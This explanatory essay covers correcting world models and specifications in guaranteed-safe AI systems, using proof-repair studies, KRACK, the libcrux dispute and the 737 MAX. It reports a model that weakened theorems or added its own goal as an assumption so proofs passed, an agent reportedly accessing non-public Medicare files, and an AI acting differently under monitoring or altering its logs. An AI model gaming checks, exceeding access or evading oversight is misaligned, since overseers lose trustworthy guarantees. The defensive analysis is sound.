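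Larger specifications also seem to take disproportionately more effort to prove. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, reports that effort on seL4 grew in proportion to proof length, and that proof length grew with the square of the property's size. If both patterns hold elsewhere, doubling the size of a property means about four times as much effort to prove it.

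AI agents may greatly reduce the work of repairing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, for 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including building a new verification framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers didn't have to inspect the proofs by hand, because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

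The 102 days cover a first verification, so they don't show how much work it would take to repair the proof after a later change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also put a lot of effort into designing the specifications and writing prompts, which totaled about three times the length of their paper. I expect engineers to need much of that effort when they correct a world model, because someone still has to decide what the corrected model should contain.

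### Retraining a neural controller

After correcting a world model, engineers often have to retrain a neural controller too, because the old one was trained on a model that got the brakes wrong. A proof about a neural network is often a long search through cases rather than a chain of lemmas, so engineers reuse it differently.

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and otherwise output 0. A verifier calculates limits on the network's output over a range of inputs, for example to show that the network always brakes when an obstacle is within 14.5 m. If the limits are too loose to show this, the verifier picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is not. It keeps splitting cases until it can verify each one. The result is a tree whose leaves are the verified cases.

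In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse this tree after a network changes. The verifier checks each old leaf against the new network and splits only those that fail, instead of starting again with one large case. It can also drop splits that helped little last time.

Reusing the old leaves is sound because a unit's input is either positive or not, whatever the network's weights, so the leaves still cover every possibility. The verifier does not assume that anything else in the old proof still holds.

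Suppose the old tree has 1,000 leaves. Each split replaces one case with two, so the verifier examined 999 larger cases before reaching the leaves, for a total of 1,999. If the new run starts from the leaves, it examines only 1,000 cases when they all pass. If 50 fail and each needs one more split, it examines 1,100.

The old splits are most useful when retraining changes the network only slightly. If the engineers train a new network from scratch, a unit in the same position may compute something completely different. If they change the number of units, some of the old splits may refer to units that no longer exist.

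Engineers can skip this step if the safety guarantee rests on a gate and a backup controller instead of the network.

### Replacing a false assumption in CertiGC

CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory another program no longer needs. A recent repair of its proof resembles correcting a world model because the developers had to replace an assumption that was no longer true.

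CertiGC sorts objects in memory by age and can collect the young ones without searching all the old ones. The original proof assumed that no old object points to a younger one, which was true as long as programs couldn't change an object after creating it. When the developers extended CertiGC to allow such changes, the assumption became false, and a collector that relied on it could miss a young object that was still in use.

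The new collector keeps a record of pointers from old objects to younger ones. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes finishing the collector's proof with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex proposed a weaker invariant, which allows such pointers as long as each one is in the record. Wang accepted it after judging it the right condition for the new collector. The theorem's conclusion, that collecting garbage preserves the structure of all the data the program can still reach, stayed the same.

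Codex could add or change lemmas, but it had to discuss changes to definitions with Wang. Wang also did not allow new preconditions in the program's specifications without evidence that the program needed them.

The work with Codex ran from 22 April to 3 May 2026, after a long period of manual groundwork. It took 415 prompts and 59.3 hours of agent activity, with 2,131 runs of the proof checker. Wang doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and one project can't show how well the approach would work elsewhere.

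The checker accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit compared the theorem's assumptions with the collector's specification and found that the specification still contained the old assumption from the original proof. If Wang had stopped when the theorem passed, the guarantee for the actual program would have excluded the pointers that the new version was supposed to handle. Wang used 81 prompts, about a fifth of the total, on the audit and on tidying and merging the proof.

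Engineers repairing a guaranteed-safe system should check whether the certificate still relies on the false assumption. Removing a false braking figure from a theorem doesn't help if the certificate still applies the theorem only to vehicles that meet that figure.

### How a theorem changed during repair

In CertiGC, the false assumption was left over from earlier work. Repair can also introduce new assumptions, as Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) found in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*. They were verifying a controller that pumps water through two connected tanks. It had to meet four requirements:

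- Neither tank overflows.
- The water settles near its target level within a limited time.
- It stays there while the target is unchanged.
- The system performs acceptably for enough of the time.

The researchers began with nine Isabelle files containing ten unfinished proofs. They used ChatGPT to suggest proofs and lemmas, and the surrounding definitions and theorems could change during the work. They saved 23 working versions and 36 broken ones. The project grew to 16 files, which Isabelle accepted without any skipped proofs or added axioms.

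They then compared the result with their original outline. Of its 100 named definitions and theorems, 84 had the same formal content and 16 did not:

| What changed | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders and related definitions | 4 | They gained a precise meaning, which the project needed |
| Tank physics and its assumptions | 4 | The argument became sounder but covered fewer systems |
| Safety limit and its monitor | 6 | A tank filled exactly to capacity now counted as safe |
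| Main results | 2 | They now assumed three of the four requirements |

The main theorem was meant to show that the controller meets all four requirements. The new version assumed three of them, that the system settles, stays near its target and performs acceptably for long enough, and proved only that under those assumptions it doesn't overflow. The theorem was valid, so Isabelle accepted it, but its name still included "end_to_end_assurance". Anyone who relied on the name would have thought the controller had a much stronger guarantee than it did.

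Some of the changes were improvements, so 16% isn't an error rate. The researchers also classified the changes themselves. They had no comparison project without AI, so the study can't show whether AI makes this kind of drift more common. It does show that a working build, even one with no skipped proofs, isn't enough evidence that a repair succeeded.

The researchers rebuilt the project from the original nine files, taking lemmas from the larger version. By 31 July 2026, they had completed all ten proofs in the new plan. The final theorem no longer assumes any of the four requirements outright, but it assumes that the system's behaviour over time meets a list of conditions. They have not yet proved that the pump, sampler and controller always meet these conditions. They recorded this gap as a separate task with its own name and exact statement, so that nobody would think it had already been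 proved.

### Freezing the theorem during repair

The group enforced these limits with a tool that they describe separately in *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026). It accepts a repair only if

Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C).

R is the original set of files, R′ is the repaired set, and C is a contract listing what the repair may change. Build means that Isabelle accepts the repaired files. Conforms means that every byte outside the permitted region is unchanged, the target theorem is still there, and the repair uses no forbidden commands, such as "sorry". Isabelle checks only the repaired files, so it can't detect whether someone has changed the theorem. Conforms therefore needs the original files as well.

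The researchers tested this on 12 broken proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They tried five ways of working three times on each proof, for 180 runs. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but in six of those the model had changed protected text. In one, it had added the statement it was supposed to prove to the assumptions. In the other five, it had deleted text around the proof.

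All six unauthorised changes happened when the model could edit the whole file and try again after a failure. When it could return only the body of the proof, it made no unauthorised changes and repaired 29 of 36 proofs. A comparable method that allowed edits to the whole file repaired 31 but made three unauthorised changes. The two extra repairs hardly seem worth the risk for a safety proof. But the tests were small and used the researchers' own projects, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

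A corrected world model does require new definitions or assumptions, so engineers can't simply freeze everything at the start. For a guaranteed-safe system, a sensible order would be:

1. People correct the world model and review its new definitions and assumptions.
2. They freeze those, along with the safety specification and the statement of the theorem.
3. An AI system or an engineer repairs the proofs without changing anything frozen.
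4. If the repair needs a change to a frozen part, the work stops until a person has reviewed and approved that change.
5. Before anyone issues a new certificate, people compare the theorem's assumptions with what the certificate will promise.

New lemmas can go in a separate permitted area, because the checker verifies them and they don't alter the theorem. Review fingerprints, like those in ProofPatch, can identify older approvals that need another review. If the engineers want to change the safety requirement itself, they should decide that separately from the repair.

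Freezing prevents a repair from quietly weakening a theorem whose proof has failed. If the warehouse brakes give only 4 m/s² and the theorem is still that a 14 m gap is enough at 10 m/s, the repair should fail. But freezing doesn't guarantee that the reviewers approved the right model. CAPRI's checker is also part of the trusted base, and nobody has formally verified it.

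## Correcting the safety specification

A single measurement can show that a world model is wrong, such as a recording of a vehicle braking more weakly than the model allows. A safety specification is harder to check because it states which outcomes people accept. Suppose a vehicle stands in front of a fire exit without touching anyone. The recording shows where it stood and for how long, but people have to judge whether that was acceptable, and they may disagree even when they know all the facts.

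### What a change does to the old proof

A specification permits some behaviours and forbids the rest. The proof shows that the specification permits every behaviour the world model allows, so the effect of a revision depends on which behaviours it newly permits or forbids.

| Change | Warehouse example | What happens to the old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker specification | Touching an obstacle at under 0.5 m/s no longer counts as a collision | It already covers the new version |
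| Added requirement | The vehicle must also keep its load on | It stands, and the engineers have one new thing to prove |
| Redefined term | "Obstacle" now means anything over 30 cm tall, instead of 10 cm | Engineers have to recheck every proof that uses the word |

A weaker specification permits everything the old one did and more, so a system that met the old one also meets the new one. The system will therefore pass the check, however bad the change to the specification is.

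Adding a requirement does not invalidate the collision proof as long as the controller and the world model stay the same. If the guarantees are probabilistic, the combined risk is at most the sum of the individual risks. For example, if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a lost load is 2 in 10,000, the chance of either is at most 3 in 10,000. But if the controller has to change to meet the new requirement, the old proof applies only to the previous controller.

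Redefining a term can weaken one rule and break the proof of another. Suppose the operator raises the minimum height of an "obstacle" to 30 cm because the vehicles keep stopping for scraps of packaging. Someone who has fallen may be less than 30 cm off the floor, and so no longer count as an obstacle. The proof of the collision rule still passes because the rule is now weaker, but the rule lets a vehicle run over a person lying in front of it. The proof that a vehicle never reverses over anyone no longer works, because it relies on the vehicle reversing only when there is no obstacle behind it.

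Engineers can use a prover to check how a revision changed the specification. If the old specification implies the new one, the new one is weaker or equivalent. If the new one implies the old one, the new one is stronger or equivalent. If neither implies the other, the revision permits some things that used to be forbidden and forbids some that used to be permitted.

### A vehicle in the fire exit

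Suppose a model monitor raises an alarm, and the backup controller stops the vehicle on the 3 m of aisle in front of a fire exit. The vehicle is still there when the fire alarm sounds, and people have to squeeze past it. It has met its no-collision specification throughout, so the reviewers add a rule that a vehicle must never stand in front of a fire exit for more than 30 seconds.

To state this rule, the engineers have to add a timer and the positions of the exits to the world model. Both only add detail, so the collision proof still holds.

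The backup controller stops the vehicle wherever it is and keeps it there, because the engineers had treated any stationary vehicle as safe. The backup's invariant still rules out a collision, but it includes states in which the vehicle has been standing in front of an exit for an hour. The corrected specification classifies those states as unsafe, so the invariant no longer proves that the backup meets the specification. If the issuer suspended the fleet's certificate and every vehicle stopped, some of them might block exits at once.

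The engineers could let the backup drive the vehicle out of the 3 m zone, which would take at most 3 seconds at 1 m/s. But the backup would then need a working motor, steering and range sensor, and its own proof that it hits nobody on the way. The old backup needed only brakes, which was much of its appeal.

### When no controller can meet the new specification

Suppose the vehicle is standing in front of the exit with a person ahead and another vehicle close behind. If it moves, it may hit one of them, and if it stays, it breaks the 30-second rule, so a better controller can't help. A specification is unrealisable if, for every possible controller, the world model allows some course of events in which that controller violates the specification.

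A power failure shows the same thing more simply:

1. The world model allows the vehicle to lose power at any moment, after which its brakes lock.
2. The vehicle has to drive past the exit to do its job.
3. For any given braking distance, there is a 3 m stretch of the route from which a vehicle that loses power will come to rest in front of the exit.
4. It then stays there whatever its controller commands, so no controller can guarantee the 30-second rule.

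For simple enough models, software can find either a controller that meets a specification or a way that the environment could make every controller violate it. Engineers should run this search before anyone adopts a revised specification. A sequence of events that leads to a violation also gives the people choosing the rule a concrete case to decide.

One response is to permit a small risk. Suppose a fleet has 50 vehicles, each passes the exit 200 times a day at 10 m/s, and each loses power once in 10,000 hours of driving. A vehicle spends 0.3 s per pass on the dangerous stretch, which comes to about 6 hours a year per vehicle, or 304 hours for the fleet. The engineers should expect 0.03 blockages a year, or about one every 33 years. Slowing the vehicles to 3 m/s would reduce the danger of collisions, but it would more than triple the expected number of blockages.

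Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This might suit the exit rule, since people also leave pallets and trolleys in front of exits. The specification could limit how much the vehicles add to the risk of a blocked exit. The engineers would then have to model what people do in a warehouse without the vehicles.

Another response is to add an exception, so that the vehicle must clear the exit within 30 seconds unless moving would endanger someone. This removes the conflict with the collision rule, but in an evacuation people would crowd around the vehicle, so the exception would apply exactly when they needed the exit. Rerouting the vehicles away from fire exits is probably the best solution if the building allows it.

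The engineers might also be tempted to assume that vehicles never lose power near an exit. The proof would pass, but the error would now be in the world model, and the next power failure could expose it.

### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

WPA2, the standard that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic, is a real example of a missing requirement. A device and an access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to confirm each other's identity and agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both identities. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range read encrypted traffic. It works as follows:

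1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and replies with the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter.
4. The device encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

The encryption combines each message p with a stream of bits k, which depends on the key and the counter, to give c = p ⊕ k. (The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.) If the key and counter repeat, so does k. For two such messages,

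c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess one message can therefore work out the other, without ever learning the key.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack did not contradict the proof. The key stayed secret and the identities were genuine, as the proof had shown. But the proof did not model key installation, so it did not rule out installing the same key twice. Software makers fixed the flaw by preventing devices from resetting the counter for a key already in use.

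The added requirement was that a device never encrypts two packets with the same key and counter value. The old theorem remained true, but its model stopped once the two sides had agreed on a key, so nobody could state the new requirement in it. In 2020, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof for the patched protocol, using a model that included key installation and the counters.

### The dispute over libcrux

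KRACK involved a property that nobody had specified. In February 2026, a security company claimed that the developers of libcrux, a partly verified encryption library, had specified a property incorrectly.

The claim concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that a quantum computer should not be able to break. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a compressed number y by calculating 3329y/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Software can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then rounding down:

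⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, libcrux's formal specification for decompression adds 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). Someone had apparently reused the number from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

The formula quoted in the post is wrong, as anyone can check by hand, although Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly. It claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses, but with d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

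Symbolic Software says the program itself uses the correct formula. An attempt to prove that the program matches the specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the prover accept that part without checking it, and the error had been there since the first version of the specification in August 2024. The post also reports that the formal specification of encryption left out a step, although a comment next to it in the program described the step correctly in English.

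Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, had published its own account that day. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and invites people to look for one. He says that Cryspen has not yet verified all of libcrux and that the company's documentation lists what it has proved. He also acknowledges that specifications can be wrong. In nine years of HACL*, an older library he worked on, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

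Symbolic Software made the rounding claim in response to Bhargavan's article, so the article does not answer it. A brief search found no direct reply from Cryspen. The two accounts conflict on one point of fact. Bhargavan says that every change must pass verification of all the code before the developers merge it, but Symbolic Software says that the default settings skip the slow proofs and no automated check in the repository turns them back on.

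The dispute soon became hostile. Symbolic Software says in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes for other bugs, blocked its account and called its disclosures irresponsible. This is only one side's account. Symbolic Software sells security services and Cryspen has customers for its verified code, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

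There is good evidence that the wrong constant did not affect the running program. Symbolic Software (2026) later tested 15 widely used post-quantum implementations, and libcrux passed. bshastry (2026), a personal blog, reports that libcrux agreed with other libraries in about 10 million test runs. The error did weaken the guarantee, because a proof that the program matched this specification would not have shown that the program followed the standard.

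*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, has rewritten the preprint since the dispute began. He finds the same types of failure in libcrux and Amazon's verified encryption library, but reports that their developers differ greatly in how well they document what they have verified and in whether they run the proofs.

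Correcting the constant would change only one line, but it would redefine the decompression function, so every statement that mentions decompression would keep its wording but change its meaning. According to Symbolic Software, every part of ML-KEM's specification that expands compressed numbers uses this function, so the developers would have to recheck every proof that relies on any of those parts.

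Reviewers here could compare the specification with a published standard, an advantage they won't have in a warehouse. Even that comparison takes skill, because someone has to translate the standard. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues point out in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that standards bodies usually write in semi-formal English, which is often unsuitable for formal verification. A rule such as "keep fire exits clear" leaves the translator far more choices than a formula does.

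### Testing a revision

Engineers can start by replaying past incidents against the revised specification. It should forbid the incident that prompted the revision and still forbid the earlier ones. Engineers should also replay ordinary runs. If the 30-second rule forbids hundreds of stops that nobody minded, either the rule is too strict or people have been ignoring a real hazard.

A replay covers only what vehicles did under the old rules. A controller designed to meet the new rule may get around it in ways that no recording shows. Engineers should therefore also use a solver to generate behaviours that one version of the specification permits and another forbids.

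Comparing the old specification with the new one will reveal the case of a vehicle that stands in front of the exit for 31 seconds, but not one that leaves after 29 seconds and comes straight back, because both versions permit that. Engineers could find such gaps by having two people translate the same English rule independently and then comparing the translations. For example, one person might write that no vehicle may stand in front of the exit for more than 30 seconds at a time, while the other writes that vehicles may not occupy that space for more than 30 seconds in total in any five minutes.

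| Case | Limit on each stop | Limit on total time |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle stands there for 31 seconds | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A vehicle stands there for 29 seconds, leaves for one second and returns, over and over | Permitted | Forbidden |
| A vehicle creeps past at 1 cm/s, which takes five minutes | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Three vehicles stop there for 20 seconds each, one after another | Permitted | Forbidden |
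| Two vehicles stop there for 20 seconds each, three minutes apart | Permitted | Forbidden |

The limit on total time is clearly better in the middle three cases, but it may be too strict in the last one. Reviewers can discuss these cases without reading any logic. The method will still miss any harm that both translators overlooked, such as a load that sticks out across the exit while the vehicle stands beside it.

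The reviewers should include people from outside the development team, because developers who share a misunderstanding will probably all read a rule the same way. For the exit rule, a fire officer and a few warehouse staff would be suitable. They should judge each case before they learn what either version permits, or they may defer to the engineers. Someone outside the team should also compare the formal text with the rule the reviewers agreed on, as Symbolic Software did with the encryption standard.

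Ammann wants ARIA's tools to help people express goals and requirements, including knowledge that is tacit or divided among several groups, and to help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also wants people and AI systems to have a way to update specifications as they learn more. These are plans for the programme, and she reports no results yet.

### Who should approve a change

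The pressure to weaken a specification is strongest when a fleet is idle. In the first warehouse recording, the brakes gave only 4 m/s² and the vehicle hit an obstacle at 2 m/s. The engineers could lengthen the gap or lower the speed, or someone could suggest that an impact at 2 m/s or less shouldn't count as a collision. If the brakes always give at least 4 m/s², the failed controller would meet that specification unchanged, and the fleet could restart almost at once. But the 2 m/s limit would be based on what the vehicle happened to do, without evidence about what impact a person can safely withstand.

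Weakening a specification is sometimes right. The exit rule needs weakening if no controller can meet it, and a rule that makes vehicles brake hard for every scrap of cardboard may create new dangers. A reasonable test is whether the people approving the change would have accepted it while the fleet was running normally. They should give their reasons publicly. If they accept a weaker rule only to get through an emergency, it should expire on a fixed date.

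The developer understands the system best and should draft revisions, but it should not be able to approve a weaker specification. The operator loses money every day the vehicles stand still. An issuer that charges developers for certificates has a reason to keep them as customers. The people who work near the vehicles bear most of the risk but may have no formal say.

Who can approve a change should therefore depend on whether it strengthens or weakens the specification. The issuer could add a requirement quickly, once engineers have checked that the backup's safe state still meets the specification. Weakening the specification should require approval from a body that is independent of the developer and the operator and has members who are exposed to the risk. A redefined term, or any change that slipped in during proof repair, should count as a weakening until a prover shows that the new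 specification implies the old one.

An independent body still has to combine different opinions, and the choice of members can matter as much as the voting rule. Suppose a fire officer wants to ban standing in front of an exit, a worker would accept 30 seconds and a manager wants to allow 60. The median is 30 seconds. If two more managers join and also want 60, the median becomes 60, even though there is no new evidence about fire risk.

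Ammann treats this as an open research problem. She is interested in ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risk and in mathematical bargaining methods that work even when people's preferences are only partly known. The goal is a specification reasonably close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. Her programme has funded six teams to connect its technical work with law, governance and social values. One, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on specifications that people reach through deliberation. Another, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to preferences about safety.

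Ammann also asks which institutions could keep such decisions accountable and open to challenge after deployment. In the warehouse, the fire officer would need a way to reopen the 30-second rule after losing the vote, even if no fire has occurred.

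## Returning the revised system to service, and when that is ruled out

Once the engineers have a corrected world model, an agreed specification and verified proofs, the operator will want the warehouse fleet running again. The issuer has revoked the old certificate, so it must decide whether to grant a new one. The new proofs are relevant to that decision, and so is the failure, because it is evidence of how reliably these engineers build models.

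### What a new certificate should rest on

No standard yet sets conditions for recertifying a guaranteed-safe AI system. The work described so far suggests that an issuer should ask for five things:

| Evidence | What would be enough in the warehouse | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | The recording and a separate brake test both point to weak braking on oil | The recording also fits a late brake signal, and nobody has dealt with that |
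| A corrected model or specification | Tests on oily floors support the new braking figure | The engineers copied the new figure from the accident recording |
| Re-checked proofs | The proof passes, and its assumptions match what the certificate promises | The proof passes because someone added a dry floor to its assumptions |
| A list of other systems cleared | The issuer has traced everything that used the faulty brake test | The issuer searched only for certificates that cite the vehicle |
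| A search for similar errors | The engineers have repeated their other tests under realistic conditions | They corrected the braking figure and stopped there |

The next patch of oil may allow only 3 m/s², so the figure of 4 m/s² from the accident may be too high to reuse, even though it is the one number everybody accepts.

Engineers are most likely to skip the search for similar errors, because every proof can pass without it. The old braking figure came from a test on a dry floor. If the same team measured the range sensor in good light and the brake delay on new brakes, those figures may be too optimistic for the same reason.

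Checking only a sample of these assumptions provides weak evidence. Suppose 60 assumptions came from tests of this kind and five are wrong. If the engineers repeat 20 of the tests, chosen at random, they have a 12% chance of missing all five errors. If only two are wrong, the chance of missing both is 44%. Repeating every test that a safety proof depends on would be better, and the tools that find which assumptions a proof uses can shorten that list.

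### How far one failure should lower confidence

Suppose that before the accident the issuer was 99% confident that the fleet had one dangerous failure per million hours of driving. It assigned the remaining 1% probability to a rate of one per thousand hours. A failure then happens within the first 10,000 hours.

- At one per million hours, the chance of a failure that early is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.
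- At one per thousand hours, the chance is 1 − e^(−10), or almost 100%.
- Weighting each by its starting probability gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the low rate and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the high one.

These are nearly equal, so the issuer's confidence in the low rate should fall from 99% to about 50%.

The developer may object that the failure belongs to the old version and the engineers have fixed the fault. Whether the fix restores confidence depends on why the issuer originally held back 1%. Replacing the brake pads is enough if the issuer was worried only about one bad batch. But if it worried that the engineers' tests were too gentle, a new braking figure leaves most of that worry in place, and the worry extends to everything else the engineers have modelled. If the corrected fleet fails again within 10,000 hours, the same calculation lowers confidence from 50% to about 1%.

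The operator might offer to prove the low failure rate by driving. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of one per million hours, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−T/1,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 3 million hours, so the operator would need about 3 million failure-free hours to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one per million hours.

One vehicle would need about 340 years to complete the test. A fleet of 10,000 would need 12.5 days, but if the true rate were one failure per thousand hours, the fleet would have about ten failures in its first hour. A test run over twelve days in June would also include no winter weather. A fleet with a true rate of one failure per million hours would have only a 5% chance of passing, so the operator would need vehicles much safer than the standard to be reasonably sure of passing.

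A short trial can still rule out the worst case. If one failure per million hours and one per thousand hours were the only possible rates, about 4,600 failure-free hours would bring the issuer's confidence back from 50% to 99%. Ten vehicles could complete that in 19 days. But a fleet that fails once per 100,000 hours, ten times too often, would complete the same trial without a failure 95% of the time. A limited trial therefore makes sense as the first stage of a return to service, but it is a poor substitute for the proof.

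Splitting the claim into parts makes it easier to test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² uses. Showing that a safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 uses takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure, and two such safeguards, if independent, would fail together at most once in a million uses. After a failure, the assumption of independence is the most open to doubt, since safeguards may share a component, as the warehouse's two controllers share their brakes.

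### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service shows how much work a regulator may require after an assumption turns out to be false. The case involved no AI system, and the aircraft's certificate was based on analysis and tests, not a mathematical proof of the kind discussed here.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous model's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

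Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

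Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A real sensor fault also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots faced none of this, so their problem was much easier than the one crews would face.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20° higher than its right, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric stabiliser motor and landed safely. According to the NTSB, the captain of that flight then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but the NTSB does not mention him reporting the repeated nose-down movements.

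The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded on 7 November with an emergency order requiring crews to use a revised procedure. The FAA (2020) describes this as an interim measure. The procedure still relied on pilots recognising the problem and reacting correctly, the assumption the crash had called into question. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

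The review identified seven problems:

| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software uses both sensors |
| MCAS could act again after each correction by the pilots | It acts once each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Repeated commands could leave pilots unable to hold the nose up with the control column | The software stops while the pilots still have enough control |
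| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the warnings together | Boeing revised or added eight procedures and proposed more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A very rare flight-computer failure also required pilots to act in time | A new monitor detects the wrong commands and shuts them down |
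| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor without noticing | The repair manual requires an independent final check |

The flight-computer failure had not caused either crash. Boeing and the FAA found it by reviewing the wider safety analysis, which relied on the same assumption about pilots. An issuer should want this kind of evidence from a search for similar errors. If the review had stopped at MCAS, the aircraft could have returned to service with the same mistake in another part of its controls.

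Where practical, removing a false assumption is safer than estimating it again. Besides replacing one reaction time with a longer one, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. The warehouse equivalent would be to design the vehicle to stop safely without relying on the doubtful braking figure.

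Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and the NTSB criticised that guidance for giving no clear direction about pilots facing several alerts at once. The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing redo the affected 737 MAX assessments. According to the magazine Aerospace America, it also wanted every aircraft manufacturer to redo assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

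The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours on its review. It delegated none of the decisions about whether the MCAS changes met the rules, and it appointed an advisory board of experts who had not been involved in the original certification. It also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. Even if those had all been hours of ordinary flying without a failure, they would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,300 hours. The case for returning the aircraft therefore had to rest on the analysis and the redesign.

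The grounding ended on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in American history. Before returning an aircraft to service, airlines had to complete the required work and training and test both of its sensors. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the regulator also decided to inspect in person each new aircraft built during the grounding before giving it a certificate.

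### Whether repeated certification is safer than one proof

A common argument is that developers don't need a perfect world model before launch because they can certify a system for a short period, learn from its failures and certify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such limited periods but don't claim that these make the first model's quality unimportant. They also expect the method to get cheaper with use, since engineers can reuse specifications and verification tools for later systems.

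Engineering has often improved this way. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. But the collapses were obvious, investigators could examine the wreckage, and society survived each one. Inspectors also didn't have to worry that a bridge was concealing its defects, as an AI system might.

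Repeating a certification helps only when someone brings new evidence, because the same verifier will return the same answer each time it checks the same model, specification and controller.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on noticing failures. Suppose a world model contains an error, and each failure it causes has a chance c of being too severe to recover from. People notice, trace and correct a fraction q of the other failures. The first failure to end the sequence is either an unrecoverable one or one that leads to a correction, so the chance that disaster comes first is

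c / (c + (1 − c)q).

If one failure in ten is unrecoverable and people correct the error after the first survivable failure, the chance of disaster is 10%. If they catch only half of the survivable failures, it is 18%, and if they catch a tenth, it is 53%. If they never correct the error and the system keeps running, disaster will eventually happen. So repeated certification can be a large improvement, but it does not help when every failure is unrecoverable, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

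The Lion Air aircraft had a failure on the flight before its crash. People survived the failure and partly noticed it, but nobody traced it to its cause before the aircraft took off again. After the crash, investigators traced it to the sensor and MCAS, but the fix was still in development when the second aircraft crashed.

AI incidents can go unnoticed for longer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. The agent was not part of a guaranteed-safe system, but the delay is relevant here. A system with 30-day certificates would have come up for renewal at least once before its developer knew that anything had gone wrong. Renewal should therefore require someone to examine recordings from the previous period, including uneventful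 ones, rather than rely on an absence of complaints.

The calculation also assumes that the system does nothing to lower q. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise signs of a test and behave differently during it. A system could similarly behave well whenever a monitor is running, or alter its own logs. The developer would then see fewer failures and might take this as evidence of improvement. Engineers can make this harder by keeping the monitor, the recorder and the stop mechanism on hardware that the AI cannot write to. They need to do this before the first deployment, because they can't recover an unaltered recording afterwards.

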